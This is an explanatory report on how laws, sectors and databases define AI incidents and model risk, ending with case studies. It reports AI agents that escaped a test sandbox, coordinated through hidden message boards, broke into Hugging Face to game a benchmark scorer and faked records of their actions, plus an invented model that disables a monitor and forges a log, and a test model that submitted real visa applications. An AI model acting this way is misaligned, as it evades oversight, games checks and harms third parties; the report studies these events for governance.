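# Defining AI incidents and modelling AI risk with lessons from aviation, medicine, nuclear power and finance

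## What an incident definition and a risk model are for

Incident reporting means collecting accounts of things that went wrong, or nearly did, so that somebody can act on them. Risk modelling means working out what could go wrong, how often and how badly. Airlines, hospitals, nuclear operators and banks have done both for decades. Each sector has its own rule for which events count and its own method for estimating future events from past ones. The developers and regulators of general-purpose AI (models that can perform many different tasks and that companies build into many products) are still choosing their rules and methods.

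Defining incidents and modelling risk depend on each other. A risk estimate usually needs frequencies, which come from counting incidents, and the count depends on how an incident was defined. There is no settled definition of an AI incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the definition affects what companies monitor, report and investigate, and that databases built on different definitions may contain different kinds of event.

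### From hazard to harm

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm but has not yet produced an event. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A harm event is an event that caused harm.

The World Health Organization (WHO) illustrates the difference with a blood transfusion in *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020). In the first version, staff connect a unit of blood to the wrong patient's line but notice before the transfusion starts, which is a near miss. In the second, the patient receives the blood but is unharmed because it happens to be compatible. WHO classifies this separately as a "no harm incident" because the error reached the patient, although it is also a near miss under the plain definition above. In the third, the blood is incompatible and the patient dies. The staff made the same mistake each time, but a late check or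 a lucky blood match prevented harm in the first two versions. This is why safety specialists study events in which nobody was hurt.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which compares reporting systems in nine industries, gives AI equivalents of hazards, near misses and harm events. A dangerous capability inside a model is a hazard. If an AI system makes a political deepfake for a user and social media platforms remove it before it spreads, that is a near miss. If a system generates a cyberweapon and attackers use it, that is a harm event. The paper also adds a stage between hazard and near miss called a "situation", in which the hazard is somewhere it can do damage, as when a company releases the dangerous model to the public. People can notice an incident by its effects, but a hazard that has had no effects stays hidden until someone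 looks for it, for example by attacking the model in a test.

From here on, "incident" means a near miss or a harm event, except where a named law or sector defines it otherwise, as many do. In *Name it to tame it*, the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation whose wording many AI databases borrow, uses "AI incident" only for actual harm and calls a potentially harmful event an "AI hazard". WHO's glossary, by contrast, includes hazards among incidents.

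The main reason to count near misses is that they happen far more often than harm, so they give an organisation more cases to learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Another estimate in their review is that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harm events. However, Leape and Abookire (2005) acknowledge in their *WHO Draft Guidelines for Adverse Event Reporting and Learning Systems* that safety specialists assume near misses and real injuries have the same underlying causes, but nobody has proved it. If the errors people catch differ from the errors they miss, some near-miss reports describe problems other than the ones that cause injuries.

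A reporting threshold is the test an event must meet before someone has a legal duty to report it. It is narrower than the definition of an incident, so a hospital may log every mistake its staff notice but have to report only a few to the authorities. Lawmakers can tie the threshold to an outcome (a death), a size (a loss above some sum) or a kind of event, regardless of outcome. If they set it too high, the regulator learns of problems only after serious harm has occurred, while a threshold that is too low produces more reports than people can read. WHO mentions one large hospital in the English Midlands whose staff file 30,000 reports a year, and warns that at such volumes a hospital may lack the time and expertise to analyse them.

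The wording of a reporting threshold matters as much as how high it is set. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach notification rules. Companies then did not disclose breaches in which thieves had taken the encryption key along with the data. In states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, according to a 2023 study by Kesari that Wei and Heim cite.

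### Learning and accountability

Authorities collect incident reports for two main purposes, learning and accountability. Learning means finding out why an incident happened and changing the equipment, procedure or training so that it does not happen again. Accountability means making whoever was responsible answer for it, through a fine, a sanction or an order to put things right.

Both aims are reasonable, but they conflict because the person who made an error may be the only one who knows about it. A nurse may give a wrong dose that nobody else notices. If her report goes to people who will redesign the label, she spends an hour on paperwork. If it goes to people who can discipline her, she may lose her job, whereas she loses nothing by keeping quiet. The harder it is for anyone else to learn of the event, the more useful her report would be and the easier it is for her not to write it.

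Organisations also weigh the risks of reporting against the benefits. Leape and Abookire observe that the risk of sanctions can make hospitals reluctant to report events they are able to conceal. Since most reports to accountability systems get no response, hospitals come to see reporting as "all risk and no gain", and the systems receive relatively few reports. WHO cites studies in which reporting systems picked up only 7–15% of the cases where care had injured a patient. It attributes the shortfall mainly to culture, meaning whether staff expect a report to lead to learning or to blame. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians thought they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports. Physicians' predictions about themselves are weaker evidence than their behaviour, but they also suggest that fear of the consequences discourages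 reporting.

The usual remedy is no-blame reporting, in which the people who receive reports use them to prevent a recurrence, not to punish the reporter. This works well for near misses, because someone who caught an error before it did damage has little to fear and may deserve thanks.

Punishment can also be useful. Kesari also found that when states required firms to report cybersecurity incidents to their attorneys general, complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because the duty to report deterred careless practice. A no-blame system has no way to deal with a firm that knows about a danger and carries on. Wei and Heim find that systems serving both purposes are rare, and suggest that a government wanting both may have to build two systems. The Netherlands had a version of this when Leape and Abookire wrote. Hospitals had to tell the health inspectorate about events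 that led to death or permanent impairment, and reported less serious ones voluntarily.

The purpose of an incident register largely determines how it should define an incident. An inspector who may impose a fine needs a short list of serious events whose facts an outsider can check. An engineer looking for weak points wants a record of every event, including near misses, in which no harm occurred. When people disagree about whether a near miss counts as an incident, they often disagree about which of these two users the register is for.

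### Scenarios and estimates

A risk model is a set of scenarios leading from a hazard to a harm, with an estimate of how likely and how severe each is. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a risk model needs both the scenarios and the estimates. The scenarios let people see what has been left out, and the estimates let a decision-maker weigh one danger against another. The idea goes back to a 1981 paper by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who treated risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences?

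By that standard, much of what AI companies publish about risk falls short of a risk estimate. A score showing that a model can write working attack code describes a hazard. To estimate the risk, analysts also have to specify who would use the code, against what targets, past which defences, and with what damage. Touzet and colleagues describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output. Past incidents are another input. Where the incident record is limited, as it is for AI, analysts ask experts for their best estimates and revise them as evidence comes in.

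Safety engineers use such models in two ways. One is deterministic safety analysis, a pass-or-fail test of whether a system survives a fixed list of severe faults, regardless of how likely each fault is. For example, the designer of a nuclear plant must show that the emergency cooling still protects the core if a coolant pipe breaks and the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same moment.

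In probabilistic safety analysis, engineers estimate the likelihood and consequences of many possible accident sequences, sometimes thousands. The result is a risk profile, such as the yearly chance of a core meltdown, but somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. In its glossary entry *Deterministic (probabilistic)*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission distinguishes deterministic analysis, which considers a predetermined set of accident sequences, from probabilistic analysis, which explicitly accounts for likelihood.

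Probabilistic analysis needs counts of incidents, so changing the definition of an incident directly changes the numbers it uses. For deterministic analysis, one well-described near miss can be enough if it reveals a fault that nobody had listed.

### One year of events under four rules

Every number in this example is invented. A group of hospitals uses an AI system to draft medication orders, and pharmacists check each order before a nurse acts on it. In one year the system drafts one million orders, of which 640 contain a wrong dose. Pharmacists catch 540. The other 100 reach patients, and 40 of these errors cause harm. Extra treatment costs $5,000 for each of 36 harmful errors and $205,000 for each of the other four, a total of $1 million.

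Of the 640 errors, 25 are tenfold overdoses. Pharmacists catch 22 of these, one reaches a patient without doing harm, and two are among the four expensive harm events.

| Rule | What the hospitals count | Total | One event per | Loss on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm only | Every harm event | 40 | 25,000 orders | $1,000,000 |
| Harm plus near misses | Every wrong dose | 640 | about 1,560 orders | $1,000,000 |
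| Numerical threshold | Harm events costing $50,000 or more | 4 | 250,000 orders | $820,000 |
| Named events | Every tenfold overdose, caught or not | 25 | 40,000 orders | $410,000 |

Every row covers the same hospitals, software and patients, yet the largest total is 160 times the smallest. An insurer pricing the system would expect a loss of 41 cents per order using the list of named events, or a dollar per order using the harm-only register.

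Counting harm alone and counting harm plus near misses give the same loss, but the 600 near misses become useful when somebody proposes a change. Suppose the managers want to save money by dropping the pharmacists' check. An analyst with the full register can break the scenario into steps: 640 wrong doses per million orders, of which 100 get past the check, of which 40 do harm. Without the check, all 640 would reach patients. If 40% of them did harm, as before, the hospitals could expect 256 harm events a year and a loss of $6.4 million. An analyst with the harm-only register would have only the 40 harm events, and could not work out from them that the pharmacists were preventing some 216 injuries a year.

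The figure of 256 depends on the assumption, which Leape and Abookire flagged, that caught errors resemble missed ones. Pharmacists are probably best at spotting the most dangerous doses, in which case the true figure would be higher.

A deterministic test, by contrast, might require that no tenfold overdose ever reach a patient. The system fails this test because three did. The list of named events shows this immediately. Under the $50,000 threshold, two of the three are recorded as expensive treatments, and the third is missing because luck kept its cost below the threshold.

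Even under the same rule, these totals can change with how the hospitals group events and how much of the harm staff report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, treats one continuous episode as one incident. If 30 of the cheaper harm events all came from a single faulty update that ran for a week, the hospitals could count them as one, and the harm-only total would drop from 40 to 11. Staff who are afraid to report harm can distort a risk estimate about as badly as a poorly chosen definition. At the 7–15% reporting rate that WHO cites, between three and six of the 40 harm events would reach the register.

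### One model, several regulators

The wrong doses in the example would all be reported to one health authority, but incidents involving general-purpose AI occur across sectors. Wei and Heim list cases in which such systems helped fraudsters take $25.6 million, deleted a company's code and assisted people planning attacks with explosives. A bank supervisor, a software customer and the police would each be concerned with one of these cases. Even a single type of event can be subject to many reporting requirements. By 2023, 22 US federal agencies had at least 45 separate requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of them duplicates.

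Suppose the tenfold overdoses in the invented case come from the model misreading a decimal comma. A bank uses the same model to process invoices and pays one of them ten times over, then recovers the money the next day. An airline uses it to prepare loading plans, and a dispatcher corrects an obviously wrong weight before take-off. The health authority has a list of overdoses, the bank's loss is too small to report, and the airline may have a near miss on file if the dispatcher recorded it. Each organisation has applied its own sector's rule correctly, but nobody has recorded the three errors as a single fault in the model. The open questions listed by Sidhu and colleagues include how to count harm spread over many deployments of one model. They also find no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses, so no such system would share the dispatcher's note outside aviation, though it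 is the warning that came with the least harm.

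## How AI laws and databases define an incident

AI-specific laws would not require a report of the dispatcher's corrected loading plan either, because with few exceptions they require one only after harm has happened. As of December 2026, they also bind fewer companies than their text suggests, because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems and New York's law does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

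### Definitions without legal force

The OECD published its definitions in 2024, after more than 18 months of work by an expert group, which drew on a survey of the terms other industries use for incidents. An AI incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly. The definition of an AI hazard is the same, except that the event "could plausibly lead" to harm. The term therefore does not distinguish near misses, such as a deepfake that platforms remove before it causes harm, from dangerous conditions that have produced no event, such as a dangerous model stored on a server.

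The OECD set no minimum severity for an incident, so harm as minor as a bruise counts. It uses separate terms for more severe events, such as "serious AI incident" and "AI disaster", and lets each government choose which events to cover. The definitions are meant to let regulators in different countries use the same terms, and they don't require anyone to report anything.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, defines an incident more loosely. Its current wording, quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, is an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. "Alleged" means that the editors do not need proof, and "near harm" covers near misses. The database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* explains that experts still disagree about what counts as artificial intelligence, so the editors accept or reject cases under a set of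 rules that grows as new cases arrive. This approach suits a catalogue but would not suit a law, because a company has to know in advance what it must report.

### The EU's serious incident

The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", in Article 3(49), is narrower than the OECD's definition in almost every clause.

| Clause | OECD "AI incident" | EU "serious incident" |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of event | Event, circumstance or series of events | Incident or malfunctioning |
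| Origin | Development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems | An AI system |
| People | Injury or harm to health | Death, or serious harm to health |
| Critical infrastructure | Disruption | "Serious and irreversible disruption" |
| Rights | Violations of human rights, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights | Infringement of EU-law obligations protecting fundamental rights |
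| Property and surroundings | Harm to property, communities or the environment | Serious harm to property or the environment |

Read literally, the infrastructure clause excludes many disruptions because it covers only those that are serious "and irreversible". If an AI system blacks out a region for six hours and engineers then restore the power, the clause does not apply, though another clause would if somebody died. The rights clause does not include the word "serious", so on the wording alone, one unlawful rejection of a job applicant could qualify even though the blackout does not. The definition is also circular, since a serious incident is a kind of "incident" and the Act never defines that word.

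The European Commission's *Article 73* sets deadlines for reporting incidents. The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must report to the market surveillance authority (the national product regulator) of the country where the incident occurred. The report is due as soon as the provider establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that affects people in several countries. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

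Other EU reporting laws take precedence in some cases. For AI that is part of a medical device, for instance, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights, while deaths and injuries are reported under the rules for devices.

It is unclear whether Article 73 applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and what their providers must do. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The list of postponed provisions does not include Article 73, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date. But the *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvia's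 central bank, Latvijas Banka, apply the later dates to incident reporting too.

The central bank's interpretation is more convincing because Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk do not apply yet. If the bank is right, nobody has to report under Article 73 in December 2026.

Many systems will remain outside the reporting duty even after 2027. The Omnibus exempts a system that is already on the market when the rules begin, unless its design later changes significantly, and the exemption extends to new units of the same type and model. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore be exempt until its design changes significantly. But providers and users of systems for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

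The European Commission has not settled what "serious" means either. The Act required it to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but it released a draft on 26 September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The Latvian central bank still lists the document as a draft.

### General-purpose models in the EU

Since 2 August 2025, a separate EU duty has required companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. These are broadly the most capable models, whose failures could spread through many products. The Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) does not cover this duty.

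The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises its reporting timetable. Signatories must send a first report within two to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must also look for incidents involving their models in the press, research papers and incident databases.

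ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that a company that signs the Code must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure even if it has only a reasonable suspicion that its model was the cause. The Code also sets a five-day deadline, which Article 73 does not, for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which are needed to run a copy).

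The Code's commitments apply over a model's whole lifecycle, including before release, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Act is less clear, because its definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A company that has not signed the Code could argue that the Act does not cover an accident with an unreleased model.

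### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers "frontier developers", companies that train a broadly capable model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as any of four things:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, resulting in death or bodily injury
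- harm from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

California's clause on model weights applies only if someone is hurt. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would have no duty under that clause to tell California, but the EU Code would require it to report the breach within five days.

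The developer must report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The reporting form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use, so the law clearly covers unreleased models. It covers training less completely because, read literally, it treats a model as a frontier model only once its training has used more than 10²⁶ operations.

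Sidhu and colleagues describe an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act that tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. On 27 March 2026, the governor signed amendments that replaced that test with California's definition, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The New York and California laws now differ mainly in their reporting deadlines. In New York, developers must report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. City & State New York (2025) reported that California's rule applies only once an incident has definitely occurred. Suppose an engineer finds strong evidence of an incident on 1 March and the company confirms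 it on 12 March. The New York report would be due by 4 March. The California deadline would be 27 March if "discovering" an incident means confirming it, which the statute does not specify.

| Definition and status in December 2026 | Must harm have happened? | How severe? | Who reports? | To whom? | How fast? | Training and internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident (no legal force) | Yes; possible harm is a "hazard" | Any harm | Nobody has to | – | – | Yes, "development" counts |
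| AI Incident Database (voluntary) | No, near harm counts | Any harm | Anyone | The database's editors | No deadline | Yes, if the case becomes known |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed to December 2027 and August 2028) | Yes | Death or serious harm; irreversible disruption of infrastructure; any infringement of the listed rights obligations | Provider | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | No, only systems on the market |
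| EU Code of Practice (voluntary; the duty behind it is in force) | Usually; a serious cybersecurity breach also counts | Broadly as in the AI Act | Signatories with systemic-risk models | AI Office | 2 to 15 days | Yes, the whole lifecycle |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Yes, except for deception | One injury, or a catastrophic risk | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | Internal use yes; training above 10²⁶ operations |
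| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | As in California | As in California | Frontier developer | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in danger | As in California |

### Catastrophic risk and the deception clause

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

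The restriction to certain kinds of conduct matters as much as the numerical thresholds. If 60 hospital patients died because an AI system misread a decimal comma when drafting their doses, the death toll would be high enough, but the error probably wouldn't count as any of those kinds of conduct.

These figures do not apply to the clauses on stolen weights and loss of control, where one bodily injury is enough. They do apply to the clause on harm from a catastrophic risk. That clause most naturally means that the full toll must occur, since a risk of more than 50 casualties has hardly materialised if 12 people are hurt. But the text does not rule out counting any harm from the early stages of such an event.

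The deception clause applies the same figures to possible future harm. Nobody has to be hurt, but the deception must show that a catastrophe on that scale has become materially more likely. This is the closest California comes to an unconditional trigger, which would require a company to report a named kind of event whether or not harm has followed.

In an invented example of how the clause works, a developer uses an unreleased model to maintain the developer's own software. The model switches off a monitoring tool and writes a false log entry to hide the change, and staff notice within the hour. The false entry is a deceptive technique used against the developer during ordinary work, and it defeats monitoring. Reasonable engineers could disagree about whether the model's behavior meets the remaining condition, that it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. One might argue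 that a model able to hide a small change could hide a large one, while another might reply that the tool guarded nothing important.

The clause would not apply if the model had switched off the tool openly, because there would be no deception, or if it had deceived a customer instead of the developer. The law also exempts deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", presumably because researchers who provoke it on purpose would otherwise have to report their own experiments. The exemption does not cover deception in a test of something else, such as hacking skill. This limit matters for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

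The weak point is that the developer judges the risk, and usually nobody else has the logs. SB 53 offsets this a little by letting the public submit reports and by providing a channel for employees. Even so, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists getting enough information about serious incidents to the government among California's remaining tasks.

### Why public databases cannot replace official reports

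Public databases can record only what becomes known outside the company, so they don't fully fill these gaps, even though they have no casualty threshold and some accept near misses. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor draws on news reports. The AI Incident Database also takes submissions from the public, and runs a leaderboard to encourage them. The AIAAIC Repository's definition of an incident requires that the event "becomes public".

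Much of what goes wrong with AI never reaches the press. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3% of incidents, and automated monitors inside the companies caught the rest. Many of the incidents were presumably service faults of no public interest, but a near miss would show up in the same internal alerts, which journalists don't see.

Databases also have no investigators. The AI Incident Database is modelled on commercial aviation, but its editors note that the US aviation database relies on flight logs and expert investigations, and they have nothing equivalent for AI. Finding out why an AI agent deleted a company's files requires a record of the user's instructions, the agent's actions and any recent change in its permissions. News stories rarely contain these details, and an editor cannot compel a company to provide them. Regulators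 sometimes can. The EU's AI Office, for example, may enter a company's premises, copy its data, question its staff and seal its records, but only for the AI systems it supervises.

Press coverage is also a poor basis for estimating risk. It over-represents newsworthy failures, and a rise in database entries may mean only that reporters have become more interested. The databases do not record how often people used a system without trouble, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from them. The entries are also difficult to sort. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, but Sidhu and colleagues found that its editors had not applied any of them to the whole collection.

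One advantage of the databases over official reports is that anyone can read them. California exempts critical safety incident reports from its public records law, and its Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, once a year from 2027. People outside government will still depend on press-based databases to learn about individual cases.

### One incident or many

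Neither the laws nor the databases settle how to count repeated failures of the same model. The clause on catastrophic harm in California's SB 53 requires the harm to arise from "a single incident", a phrase the law does not define. Suppose that copies of one AI agent, all with the same flaw and no human oversight, defraud 600 companies of $2 million each. If the common flaw makes this a single incident, the total loss of $1.2 billion exceeds the law's $1 billion threshold. If each fraud is a separate incident, the largest loss is $2 million and the clause does not apply.

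Aggregation means counting small incidents with the same cause as one larger incident. The OECD's definition permits this, since a "series of events" can be one incident, but it gives no test for when separate events form a series. The closest the EU AI Act comes to a test is its definition of a widespread infringement, which covers breaches that share common features, are committed by the same operator in at least three member states at the same time, and have caused or are likely to cause harm. However, the definition applies only to breaches of EU law that protects individuals' interests, so a flaw that breached no such law would not qualify, however widespread it was.

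Dating an incident is similarly difficult. The Commission's reporting template has fields for an incident's start and end but, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, defines neither. The end could be the day the company repaired the system or the day the harm stopped, which may be months later. An engineer who wants to know how often models develop dangerous flaws would count the 600 frauds as one case, while an insurer who wants to know how many clients will make a claim should count 600. A register can serve both by keeping one record for the flaw and noting the number of occurrences. A legal threshold needs a single definition, because a developer has to know which total to compare with the billion dollars.

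Some harm is a standing condition, meaning that it continues over time and is spread over many people, with no single event to report. For example, if a screening model slightly lowers the chances of applicants from one group, the harm continues for as long as employers use the model. The OECD's word "circumstance" is broad enough to include such harm, and the EU clause on fundamental rights may be too. Detecting the harm is harder than fitting it into a definition. Sidhu and colleagues warn that providers may be unable to see such diffuse effects and must rely on reports from the people affected. But an applicant sees only one rejection, which looks the same whether the model was biased or not.

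## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in and the reporting thresholds

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions on a computer with little supervision. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack another company. California officials later said the state's AI law did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

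### What the agents did

OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could hack. In ExploitGym, each agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It meant the agents to work alone, without access to the open internet.

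The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that studies AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to leave one another messages. Between 8 and 13 July, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

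The benchmark contributed to the attack. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. Many agents therefore had an impossible task and looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. They had already worked out how to produce the code that proves success, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They broke into Hugging Face hoping to see other runs of the benchmark and learn how the scorer worked. Early press reports said the agents wanted to steal the answers, a motive that Wijk and colleagues think mattered less. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they expected it to help the group.

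Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the incident to its own tests. In its 16 July account, Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. The break-in was a harm event, not a near miss, because intruders got into the company's servers. But nobody was hurt, and KQED reported that month that it was still unclear whether the intruders had taken customer data.

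### What the investigators could not examine

The investigation was voluntary and narrow. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and answered seven agreed questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. By OpenAI's account, its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigation did not cover either of these matters, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the quality of the company's response. OpenAI did not pay for the work, but it could remove any non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so.

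The investigators also could not read more than a fraction of the roughly 1,300 records of agents' activity, many of them millions of words long, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that took them some time to catch, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. At least 96 of the records contained actions that the agents had faked.

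Despite this, the figures for the scale of the attack are fairly solid. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the message board. The report has much less on causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had called for investigations, which could take weeks or months, to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The published report does neither. It also leaves open what OpenAI knew in May and how it responded, which a regulator would probably ask about first.

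### Why California required no report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the news site Mission Local.

Under three of the law's four clauses, whether the break-in had to be reported depends on the harm it caused. The agents had escaped OpenAI's control in the ordinary sense, but the clauses on loss of control and model weights require death or bodily injury. The clause on catastrophic harm can cover an unsupervised cyberattack like this one, but only if it causes more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

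The deception clause is harder to dismiss because it does not require an injury. The law exempts only tests "designed to elicit" deception. ExploitGym tests hacking, so the exemption does not appear to cover it, although KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The agents faked some records of their own actions, which developers rely on to monitor their models. However, Wijk and colleagues found only small-scale fakes, and wherever agents explained why they wanted to alter records, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not a person. For the clause to apply, OpenAI would also have had to conclude that the deception showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

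Snow spoke 16 days before the investigators published their evidence of faked records. The Office of Emergency Services did not change its position afterwards. In September a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The officials may well be right about the deception clause, but the answer is less clear than their statements suggest.

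SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that SB 53 became weaker after the technology industry lobbied.

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. On 21 August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. Because of the word "could", conduct would qualify even if it caused no injury,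 and the break-in would clearly qualify. But the words "third party" would exclude the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which might have been the earlier warning.

California's legislative session was almost over when OpenAI made the request. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described the law's definition as narrow and found that no AI breakout had clearly met it. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, and New York's RAISE Act use essentially the same definition, so a second attack like this one would probably not be reportable in those states either.

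California officials say OpenAI did not have to report the break-in, but the state is suing the company over it. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and later subpoenaed OpenAI (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On 16 November he sued, arguing that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

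### Why the EU received a report

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, though it is unclear whether it had to. As Fischer and Presta point out, the break-in arguably falls outside every part of the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Nobody died or fell ill. Even if a platform for sharing models counted as critical infrastructure, the disruption would have to be "irreversible". The break-in is most likely to qualify as "serious harm to property", if that phrase covers a company's servers and data. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

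It is also unclear which model the duty covered. The Act excludes research models that are not yet on the market, and this exclusion could apply to the model that ran about 95% of the agents. OpenAI would then have a clear duty only for the few agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, criticises the EU rules for not requiring an independent investigation into what had gone wrong. It adds that developers do not have to share what they learn with the rest of the industry. The AI Office can investigate if it chooses, and Fischer and Presta report that it has since opened an investigation after judging OpenAI's disclosure insufficient. The EU therefore got further than California's reporting system, but only because OpenAI sent a report that may not have been required and the AI Office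 decided to follow it up.

### Twenty visa applications

A second case also tests the definitions, though it caused far less harm. In October 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that a model under test had submitted visa applications to a live US government website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a visa form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on the State Department's site and submitted that instead (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). It filed 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip*, 2026). The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems. Anthropic reported the episode to the government itself and revised its evaluations.

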